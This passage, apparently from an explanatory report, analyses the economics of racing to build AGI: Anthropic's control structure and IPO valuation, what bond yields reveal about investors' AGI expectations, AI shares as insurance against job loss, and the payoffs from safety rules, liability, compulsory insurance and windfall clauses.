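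Anthropic might be much cheaper for the government to control. The class T and class F shares together let their holders choose the board, but neither class has a claim on profits. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just these shares, perhaps after a dangerous breakthrough or at the start of a war. It would probably owe some compensation, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but the amount might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking at the time. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares and might have a weak case for compensation, because Anthropic had already told them that its directors could put other interests first.

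Porcaro presents a seizure at a discount as possible but does not predict it. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and judges could be sceptical of such a new legal approach. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus, while Porcaro thinks Anthropic may have omitted the risk of a seizure at a discount.

How much shareholders lose from a government seizure depends mainly on the price the government pays. Once the firm in the example has spent its 10, but before anyone knows the outcome, the shareholders' claim is worth 20 on average. If the government paid 20, they would be no worse off on average. If it paid 5, they would lose 5 overall instead of expecting to gain 10.

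Governments can also hurt a developer without taking it over. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. Its willingness to fight in court shows that the law still gave it some protection, though the dispute did it considerable harm.

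### Whether profits would reach shareholders

A company can be very profitable and still pay its shareholders nothing for years. Mowshowitz titles one part of his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus "There Will Be No Dividends". *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times report in The Irish Times, predicted that the company would be asking investors for patience during its first years on the stock market as it spent billions.

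Growing technology companies often pay no dividends. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid none for almost twenty years after it listed, and its shareholders did very well by selling their shares. But the buyers bought those shares because they expected the company to distribute its profits eventually, or to be able to.

Shareholders lose nothing by waiting if the company earns a good return on the money it keeps, but they can lose a lot if it earns nothing. At a discount rate of 7%, a payment of 50 that arrives ten years late is worth only about 25, which cuts the shareholder's expected payoff in the example from +10 to about zero.

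Instead of paying its profits to shareholders, an AGI developer could use them to train an even more powerful system, buy chips before its rivals do, or fund safety research and charity. Anthropic has legal room to make such choices because it is a public benefit corporation. Its co-founders own ordinary shares as well as their controlling share, so they also gain from a high share price, but they might care more about how AGI is used than about getting richer.

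### What the money would be worth

OpenAI's warning about money after AGI could come true in more than one way. If machines made most goods almost free, extra money would add little to an investor's life. A government could also distribute scarce goods such as land by some method other than price. But money could easily remain useful, because people would still compete for the best locations, original works of art and other people's time.

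The value of a payout also depends on the investor's other income. In the model Jones uses, a person who becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar one-tenth as much as before if the risk-aversion parameter γ is 1, and one-hundredth as much if γ is 2.

When an investor has put only a small part of their wealth into the developer, the value of their share depends on how AGI affects the rest of their finances. If AGI makes them ten times richer anyway, a prize of 50 is worth only 5 to them when γ is 1 and 0.5 when γ is 2. Their expected payoff from the attempt falls to −8 or −9.8, so the share is a poor investment. If AGI instead takes their job and halves their income, each dollar is worth four times as much to them when γ is 2. The prize is then worth 200 and the expected payoff rises to +70, which makes the same share a very good investment.

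### AI shares as insurance

People who fear losing their jobs to AI may buy AI shares even if they expect a modest return. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive by assuming a small chance each year of an "AI singularity", a sudden improvement in AI that makes the economy much more productive but gives most of the gains to the owners of AI businesses.

In the main version, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% and halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 75% of what it did before (0.5 × 1.5). AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%.

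The household is quite risk-averse (γ = 4), so after losing a quarter of its consumption, it values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before. AI shares pay much more when the household needs the money most, so it will pay a higher price for them beforehand. Chen measures this with the price-dividend ratio, a share's price divided by its annual dividend.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | Ratio for AI shares | Ratio for other shares |
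|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. The risk of extinction reduces this premium, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance that AI dividends provide.

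The model's numbers can also be used to estimate roughly how much insurance a person would need. Suppose a worker who spends $50,000 a year would lose a quarter of it, or $12,500. At a price-dividend ratio of 15.5, about $88,000 of AI shares would make up the loss, because their dividends would rise from roughly $5,700 a year to $18,200. Many of the workers with the most to lose could not afford that many shares.

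AI shares insure a worker against losing wages to AI only if every condition for a payout holds. If the state seized the profits, or the company kept them to train its next model, the worker could lose both wages and dividends. AI shares can also crash because of weak demand while AI continues to replace workers, particularly if competition passes the gains on to customers.

The public also can't buy much of the AI industry, because founders and early investors hold some of it and some of the companies that will profit do not exist yet. Chen finds that if households could buy all of these claims, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium on AI shares would disappear. Anthropic's listing let ordinary investors buy shares in one large developer, but they still can't invest in companies that haven't been founded.

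Chen also argues that people who can't insure themselves may try to stop AI even when it would probably benefit them. In one example, a singularity that leaves the household better off is more than twice as likely as one that leaves it worse off. A very cautious household would still give up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent both kinds.

AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen acknowledges in the preface that the formal claim about blocking AI is wrong as written, though it holds if there is no risk of extinction. The numerical example includes a 5% risk of extinction. The model assigns extinction a value of zero and every living household a negative well-being, so extinction counts as an improvement.

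Government transfers could protect people who own no shares. Chen considers a much larger singularity in which total consumption rises tenfold but the typical household's consumption falls by half. If the government then took 30% of the AI owners' consumption and wasted 27% of the proceeds, the typical household would still consume 3.5 times as much as it did at the start. In the model, the AI owners would be about 22 times richer than before, even after the tax. If AI succeeded on this scale, investors could therefore pay a heavy tax and still earn a very good return, and the tax might make them less likely to lose everything to an angry public.

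### Owners of the whole market

Many people invest through index funds, which hold shares in nearly every large listed company. These investors own small stakes in both the developers and the other companies that a catastrophe could destroy, so they have more reason to be cautious than someone who owns shares only in a developer.

Suppose all the other companies in the market are together worth 400, and a catastrophe would make them worthless. Successful AGI would give them 47.5, which is 5% of the 950 that the developer does not keep, and the rest would go to the public. Now suppose that slower development would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, raise the chance of failure to 55%, and reduce the value of success by 10%.

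| Expected payoff (illustrative) | Fast development | Slow development |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the developer only | +10 | +8 |
| Owner of the whole market | −11 | +5.1 |

The developer's owner prefers to go fast, while the owner of the whole market prefers to go slowly. The market owner would prefer speed only if other companies kept almost half of the 950. If AGI instead put many of those companies out of business, the market owner would have even more reason to go slowly.

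Investors who own every developer also have less reason to want a race between them. In the two-firm lottery contest, the firms' joint expected profit would rise from 10 to 18 if each cut its spending from 5 to 1. Someone who owned both firms equally would not care which won and would prefer the lower spending. But such an owner might also want the firms to stop competing on price, which would harm customers and could break competition law.

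There are several reasons to doubt that these investors will slow development. They own chip makers and power companies that profit from the race. Slowing listed companies might achieve little if unlisted or foreign developers continued at full speed. Even a perfectly consistent owner of the whole market would count only the 400 that other companies would lose in a catastrophe, while society would lose 10,000.

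Public shareholders also have little voting power at some leading AI companies. Porcaro reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes, and that the founders and other leaders of Alphabet hold shares with ten votes each. At Anthropic, public shareholders cannot win a general vote against the founders. Index funds could try to persuade the people in control. They could also refuse to buy new shares, but a fund that promises to copy an index generally has to hold whatever is in it.

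## What market prices say about the expected outcomes

The prices of AI shares and government bonds give some evidence of the outcomes investors expect. But nobody pays for returns they could never use, so a share price reflects only the outcomes in which the share pays and money is still useful.

### Two companies and the risk of extinction

Suppose investors can buy the developer in the running example or a grocery chain. The grocery chain is worth 100 as long as humanity survives, whether or not anyone builds AGI. The developer has already spent its 10, so its shares are a claim to 50 if it succeeds and to nothing otherwise. Leaving out interest and investors' dislike of risk, the prices would be:

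| Chances of success, failure and extinction (illustrative) | Developer | Grocery chain | Developer's price as a share of the grocer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 0% | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 36%, 54%, 10% | 18 | 90 | 20% |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 15 | 90 | 17% |

In the second row, the risk of extinction lowers both prices by a tenth, so an investor could not detect it by comparing the two companies. In the third row, which is the running example, extinction replaces some of the failures. The developer's price rises relative to the grocer's, even though the only change is the added risk that the developer's product kills everyone. In the last row, extinction replaces some of the successes and the developer's relative price falls, but a higher chance of ordinary failure would have the same effect.

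According to Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect in the cases where money still matters to them. The ratio is therefore unaffected by the possibility of extinction or of a future so rich that nobody needs more money. The possibility of a survivable disaster can affect it, because lawsuits would hurt an AI developer more than a grocer.

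Extinction risk lowers all asset prices together. If investors saw a 10% chance of extinction within a year, a safe bond that pays 100 next year would fall from 100 to 90, and its buyer would earn 11% if the world survived. Economists have therefore looked at interest rates for signs that investors expect AGI.

### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from people's reasons to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If enough people expected either, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. In the simplest version,

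real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + weight × growth

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting a year. The weight measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, as γ does in Jones's models.

With impatience of 1%, a weight of 1 on growth and no risk of extinction, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 29% yearly risk of extinction with growth still at 1% would also give 31%, so an investor could not tell from a high rate whether others expected rapid growth or extinction.

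These figures assume everyone is certain of what will happen. A lower probability affects long-term rates much less. Suppose the ordinary 30-year rate is 2%, so a promise of 100 in 30 years costs about 55. If investors see a 10% chance that extinction or extreme abundance will make the payment useless to them, they will pay about 50 for it. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds only 0.4 percentage points to the yearly rate.

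| Chance that the payment will be useless (illustrative) | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75% at the end of March 2026. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. A rate of 2.75% is consistent with a 20% chance of an extreme outcome if the ordinary rate is 2%, but with no chance if the ordinary rate is already 2.75%. Halperin concludes only that investors do not confidently expect 30% growth soon, and says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. He thinks monetary policy probably explains most of the rise in rates since the pandemic, and that borrowing to build data centres has probably added to it.

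In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low 30- to 50-year rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Judging by the table, investors may instead have seen a modest chance of transformative AI, which barely moved the rate.

### Growth, death and saving in the data

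The test works only if real interest rates rise with expected growth. Chow and colleagues measured real rates mainly with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

In surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, a rise of one percentage point in the ten-year growth forecast went with a rise in real interest rates of between 0.2 and 1 points, and about half a point on average. Even at that average, expected growth of 30% would imply a real rate of about 17%. But forecasters did not expect growth anywhere near 30% in any of these countries, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

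Most of the evidence on how the prospect of death changes people's behavior comes from individuals facing their own risks. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. It is less clear how a whole economy would respond to a danger that everyone shared.

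The same formula shows why it is hard to infer expected growth from a rising or falling stock market. With impatience of 1% and a weight of 2, an increase in growth from 2% to 5% raises the interest rate from 5% to 11%. The share price of a company whose dividends grow as fast as the economy would then fall from 33 times its yearly dividend to 17 times, because the interest rate rises more than growth does. With a weight of 1, the price would not change.

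### Objections to the test

Prices may not reflect a belief that few traders hold, especially if it is expensive to bet on. A trader who expects AGI can borrow a 30-year bond, sell it for 55 and hope to buy it back for less. If other investors come to agree within a year and the rate rises from 2% to 4%, the bond falls to 32 and the trader gains 23. If the rate falls to 1% for an unrelated reason, the bond rises to 75 and the trader loses 20. A trader who is right about AGI could therefore run out of money long before it arrives. The bet must also pay off early, since the winnings would be useless after human extinction.

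Many people who expect rapid change have invested in AI companies instead of trading bonds, which earns them much more if they are right that AI will succeed. Their beliefs therefore affect share prices more than bond prices.

Uncertainty can lower interest rates even when people expect faster growth. If AI might make a household much richer or much poorer, the household may save more in case things go badly. With a weight of 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 3% adds two percentage points to the interest rate. But if growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around its expected value, precautionary saving lowers the rate by the same amount.

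The effect on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth, since economic growth "is not really one thing" (Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, 2025). Chow and colleagues accept that new products could keep money valuable however rich people became. For example, if AI produced a treatment for ageing, people might want to save more to afford it. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in that case.

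Another objection to treating low interest rates as evidence against AGI is that the gains may be shared unevenly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, but the people who hold safe bonds may earn less from their work. Because they expect to be poorer, they save more and accept a lower return.

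### Bond yields around AI model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how they changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they tracked the yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, so it falls when the price rises.

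Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the interest-rate test, they would have risen if investors had seen the releases as steps towards explosive growth or extinction. For a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end, a 0.1-point fall in yield raises the price by about 1%. Much of the movement in yields came before the release, possibly because some outsiders had already tried the models. The chip maker Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 index mostly behaved as they did at other times.

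To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce such a large movement about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release. The figure was 13% in the 30-day window, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

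They then sorted the releases by how forecasts for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell mainly around those releases. It moved later around the time of the other 13, and yields did not change significantly. Leaving out any one release made little difference to this pattern.

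The simplest explanation, that investors came to expect slower growth or less risk of an extreme outcome, requires very large changes in their expectations. Over all 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to remove most of ordinary growth. For the risk to fall that much, investors must have put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more to begin with. Lower risk also can't be the full explanation, because ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, and a change in extinction risk alone would not affect that ratio.

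Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives, including Maresca's model and the possibility that AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the gain. In either case, yields could fall while investors became more optimistic about total growth.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that AI might also make government debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises public spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would make the American government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. Slight optimism about AI would therefore be enough to explain the observed fall in yields. But this explanation assumes that Congress would not use the extra revenue for tax cuts. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear change in the price of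 insurance against an American default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

PIMCO, a large bond manager, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up their money for years. The premium could have fallen because government debt became safer or because investors wanted more safe savings. PIMCO benefits commercially if investors believe that AI is good for bonds.

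A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones. Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains more widely, so that bondholders needed to save less, but other differences between the releases could also explain the result.

Another puzzle is that yields did not rise around releases that seemed disappointing. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. The average probability that forecasters gave to human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points around them and by 1.3 points around the more impressive releases.

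The bond market's reaction is fairly good evidence that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about which outcome they expect. If good news about AI can lower interest rates, the original test may even lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Working backwards from Anthropic's valuation

Anthropic offered its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

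Big technology companies trade at roughly 25 to 34 times their yearly profit. Finshots' *Is Anthropic overvalued?* calculates that, at those multiples, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $59 billion to $79 billion to justify a $2 trillion valuation. A $1.5 trillion valuation would require about $44 billion to $60 billion. Anthropic had yet to earn a steady operating profit, so its buyers were paying for expected growth. Euronext carried a report that the valuation depended on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, nearly three times the third-quarter rate. If a quarter of that revenue became profit, the offer price would be about 31 times 2028 profit.

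Some doubt that profits can grow so much. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs calculated that Anthropic would need profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and that it might be worth only $144 billion. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings to justify its $2 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) makes a similar comparison with Amazon.

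Buyers also want a return for waiting. Suppose they require 10% a year, receive no dividends, and expect Anthropic to trade at 25 times its profit in 2035. The company must then be worth about $3.5 trillion on average by that year, with an average profit of about $141 billion. If buyers required 15%, the average profit would have to be about $211 billion. Many combinations of probability and profit produce the same $141 billion:

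| Chance of AGI (illustrative) | 2035 profit with AGI | 2035 profit without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $141 billion |
| 10% | $965 billion | $50 billion |
| 25% | $416 billion | $50 billion |
| 25% | $566 billion | 0 |
| 50% | $283 billion | 0 |

A buyer who thinks AGI is impossible and one who sees a 10% chance of it could both pay $83 a share. The $965 billion profit in the second row is about 3% of the world's office wages, so the buyer doesn't have to believe that Anthropic would keep much of the value it created. In the last two rows, the price would be the same whether the cases without profit were bankruptcies or extinctions.

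The price may not reflect a careful forecast. Damodaran (2026) argued in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* that investors would price the company by measures such as its current sales rate instead of estimating its value. Some investors may also have bought the shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. In Chen's model, such demand can make AI shares expensive even when their expected payoff is modest.

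Anthropic's first day of trading shows how loosely its share price was tied to any forecast. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). About half an hour later they were near $97, and they closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). The early drop took roughly $260 billion off the company's value, and investors are unlikely to have learned enough about AGI in half an hour to explain it.

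Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the public bought only about 5% of the company. When so few shares are available, a small group of enthusiastic buyers can set the price, and pessimists may struggle to borrow shares to sell short.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Anthropic went public during a wider fall in AI shares. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut,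 according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Investors might have decided that AGI was less likely, but a fall of this size has other possible causes. In the running example, the shareholders' claim is worth 20 once the firm has spent its 10. Each of these changes in belief would cut it by a quarter:

| What investors now believe (illustrative) | Shareholders' claim | Society's expected payoff |
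|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | −610 |
| Success 30%, failure 60%, catastrophe 10% | 15 | −710 |
| The developer keeps 3.75% of the value, not 5% | 15 | −610 |
| Success 30%, failure 50%, catastrophe 20% | 15 | −1,710 |

A higher discount rate could also lower the claim to 15. If the prize is ten years away, a rise of about three percentage points in the return investors require would be enough, even if their beliefs about AI did not change.

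Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These worries concern the cost and profitability of AI more than whether AGI is possible. Slower construction might even reduce the risk of catastrophe while hurting shareholders.

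Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026) but stood about 45% above it by December 4 (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026), so they did not simply follow the rest of the industry. A general loss of faith in AGI should have hurt developers as well as chip makers. An expectation of cheaper chips would hurt chip makers but help a developer that rents computing power, although the many long contracts Anthropic has already committed to may limit that benefit. Two weeks of trading in a small fraction of one company's shares is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

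## Which rules and agreements would change the payoffs

A developer in an AGI race ignores most of the harm a catastrophe would do to other people. It also has little reason to slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on. The economic case for intervention is therefore that a rule binding every developer could make the public safer and leave the developers better off too.

The simplified race in which two firms divide their resources between speed and safety can illustrate how rules and agreements would change the payoffs. Each firm could gain 50 by winning and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. The payoffs below are discounted to the start of the race.

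| Two firms (illustrative) | A's share on speed | B's share on speed | Risk of catastrophe | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| A rule binds both | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only A keeps to the rule | 7.3% | 13.8% | 11.6% | 2.3 | 8.5 |

The rule nearly doubles both firms' payoffs. But B would earn even more by breaking it, which would leave A worse off than with no rule, so a promise to follow it would probably fail without enforcement.

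Gan finds a much larger effect with three labs. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the common rule that is best for their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance falls only to 57%.

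### Doubts about the case for intervention

The risk may be smaller than these models assume. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

A safety rule can do more harm than good if the risk is low enough. Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who ignore safety save money and move faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, precautions cost nothing, and a safe developer earns nothing when competing with an unsafe one. Two unsafe developers reach the prize in two-thirds of the time, so they earn more per year than two safe ones if the chance of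 a setback is below 33%. Below that threshold, a rule that forced both to be safe would leave them worse off.

A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will take the unsafe route until the chance of a setback reaches 78%. A rule requiring the safe route helps the developers when that chance is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, they would probably take the safe route anyway. If a setback also hurt the public, the rule would be worthwhile at a lower risk.

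Delay would also make people wait longer for new medicines and economic growth. In the running example, the chance of success is worth 400 to society on average, so at a discount rate of 5%, a year's delay costs about 19. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by at least about 0.2 percentage points, or 1.9 points if a catastrophe would cost only 1,000.

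In Gan's model, safety research also has to make progress during a delay, or even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Without that progress, slower development would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer.

Foreign rivals are another difficulty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's view that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful". According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he considers stronger global agreements unlikely. The paper responds that rivals have agreed to inspections before, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

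Even without a treaty, a country with a lead could use some of it for safety. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A country whose companies were a year ahead might be able to accept that delay without falling behind, if its rivals did not speed up.

Rules may also protect leading companies. A large developer can pay for audits and lawyers that a new competitor could not afford. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm that wanted to keep competitors out could give the same reason, so a company's support is weak evidence for or against a rule. A better test is whether the rule's burden depends on how dangerous a system is or falls equally on everyone.

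### Liability and posted collateral

In Tan's preemption model, the loss from a catastrophe does not deter a player that is certain its rival will deploy, because it would suffer the same loss either way. A liability that falls only on the first player to deploy would still discourage deploying first, because a player could avoid it by waiting. Giving the follower a share of the prize would also weaken the incentive to deploy first, because a player would lose less by coming second.

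Suppose again that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and deployment costs 10. The players deploy if the prize is above 12.5, but together they gain only if it is above 62.5.

| Added liability (illustrative) | Players deploy above | Follower's share (illustrative) | Players deploy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0% | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 20% | 20.8 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 30% | 31.3 |
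| 200 | 62.5 | 40% | 62.5 |

Either a liability of 200 or a follower's share of 40% raises the threshold to the right level. The liability has to be 200 because a catastrophe would cost the two players 100 each. Tan calls this the "double liability rule".

The two remedies give the players very different expected payoffs. With a prize of 70 and a liability of 200, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. The leader still deploys out of fear, but deployment is now worthwhile overall if the expected damages of 40 go to someone who can use them. With a follower's share of 40% instead, the leader expects to gain 3.6 and the follower 2.4, so neither has to act out of fear.

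Tan's paper describes the liability in two incompatible ways. In the equation, the developer pays only if a catastrophe happens. In the text, the developer posts money before deployment and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. If forfeiture were certain, posting only 40 would create the same incentive as a 20% chance of losing 200, because the average loss is 40 in both cases.

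But a certified developer would forfeit nothing, so the effect would depend on how hard it was to get a certificate. If a certificate required a 95% chance that the system was safe, the players would deploy it for any prize above 10.5, but together they would gain only if the prize was above 21.1. They might still deploy too early, but the chance of catastrophe would be 5% instead of 20%.

Developers would have to be charged in advance, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Tan suggests holding the money in escrow or using catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. Tan accepts that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still deter some unsafe deployments. That sum might not deter a developer that expected AGI to give it control of the world.

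Tan's rule also leaves out everyone except the two players. Making a developer liable for the full harm to society can be too strict if the developer can't also collect most of the benefits. In the running example, society would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, and the developer keeps only 5% of the benefits. Deploying a finished system is good for society if AGI is worth more than about 2,500 in total, but a developer liable for the full 10,000 would wait until AGI was worth about 50,000. A liability of roughly 450 would give a developer in Tan's race the right incentive.

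### Compulsory insurance

A developer that could not pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy insurance, so a government might have to require it. The insurer would then have a reason to demand precautions, because its own money would be at stake.

Suppose a firm worth 50 has a 10% chance of causing damage of 500, and tests that cost 3 would halve that chance. Without insurance, the firm would skip the tests, because it can lose only the 50 it is worth and they would reduce its expected loss by just 2.5. If the law required full cover and the insurer could verify the tests, running them would reduce a fair premium from 50 to 25, so the firm would run them. It would also abandon the project unless it expected to earn more than 28, the combined cost of the tests and the premium. If the insurer could not verify the tests, the premium would be 50 either way and the firm would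 skip them.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout expects insurance to be most useful against catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent them.

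AI developers would probably not buy suitable insurance voluntarily. Trout recommends requiring only a few major developers to have it, and only for catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Developers in a mutual would pay for each other's accidents and so have a reason to monitor each other. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that insures only its owner.

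Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from such a law. Insurance has the same limit as liability, because no insurer would survive human extinction to pay claims. Premiums would reflect that danger only if precautions against smaller disasters also reduced it.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a binding promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If firms pledge the whole prize, winning is no better than losing, so every firm chooses complete safety. Each firm's only payoff is then any satisfaction it gets from seeing the money go to good causes.

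A firm gains from signing if it values the donation more than its expected payoff from racing. The paper's formulas give these results when each firm knows every firm's capabilities. As before, µ measures how much capabilities vary, and e measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster.

| Firms | µ | e | Chance of disaster without the clause | Value a firm must place on the donation, as a share of the prize |
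|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 44% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% | 3% |

Firms are generally more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose by giving up the prize. When five evenly matched, hostile firms race, each expects only 3% of the prize, so almost any concern for the good causes is enough to make a firm sign.

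A clause can also work after one firm has taken the lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If both firms value donated winnings half as much as winnings they keep, a pledge to donate 75% of the prize makes the leader choose complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.625, and the other firm's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But a leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety anyway would lose by signing.

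The model depends on firms caring where the money goes. If shareholders cared only about money, they would place no value on the donation, and the clause would make the prize smaller without changing how much safety the firms choose. If firms would lose more than the prize in a disaster, a smaller prize could make them more careful, but the model leaves out those other losses.

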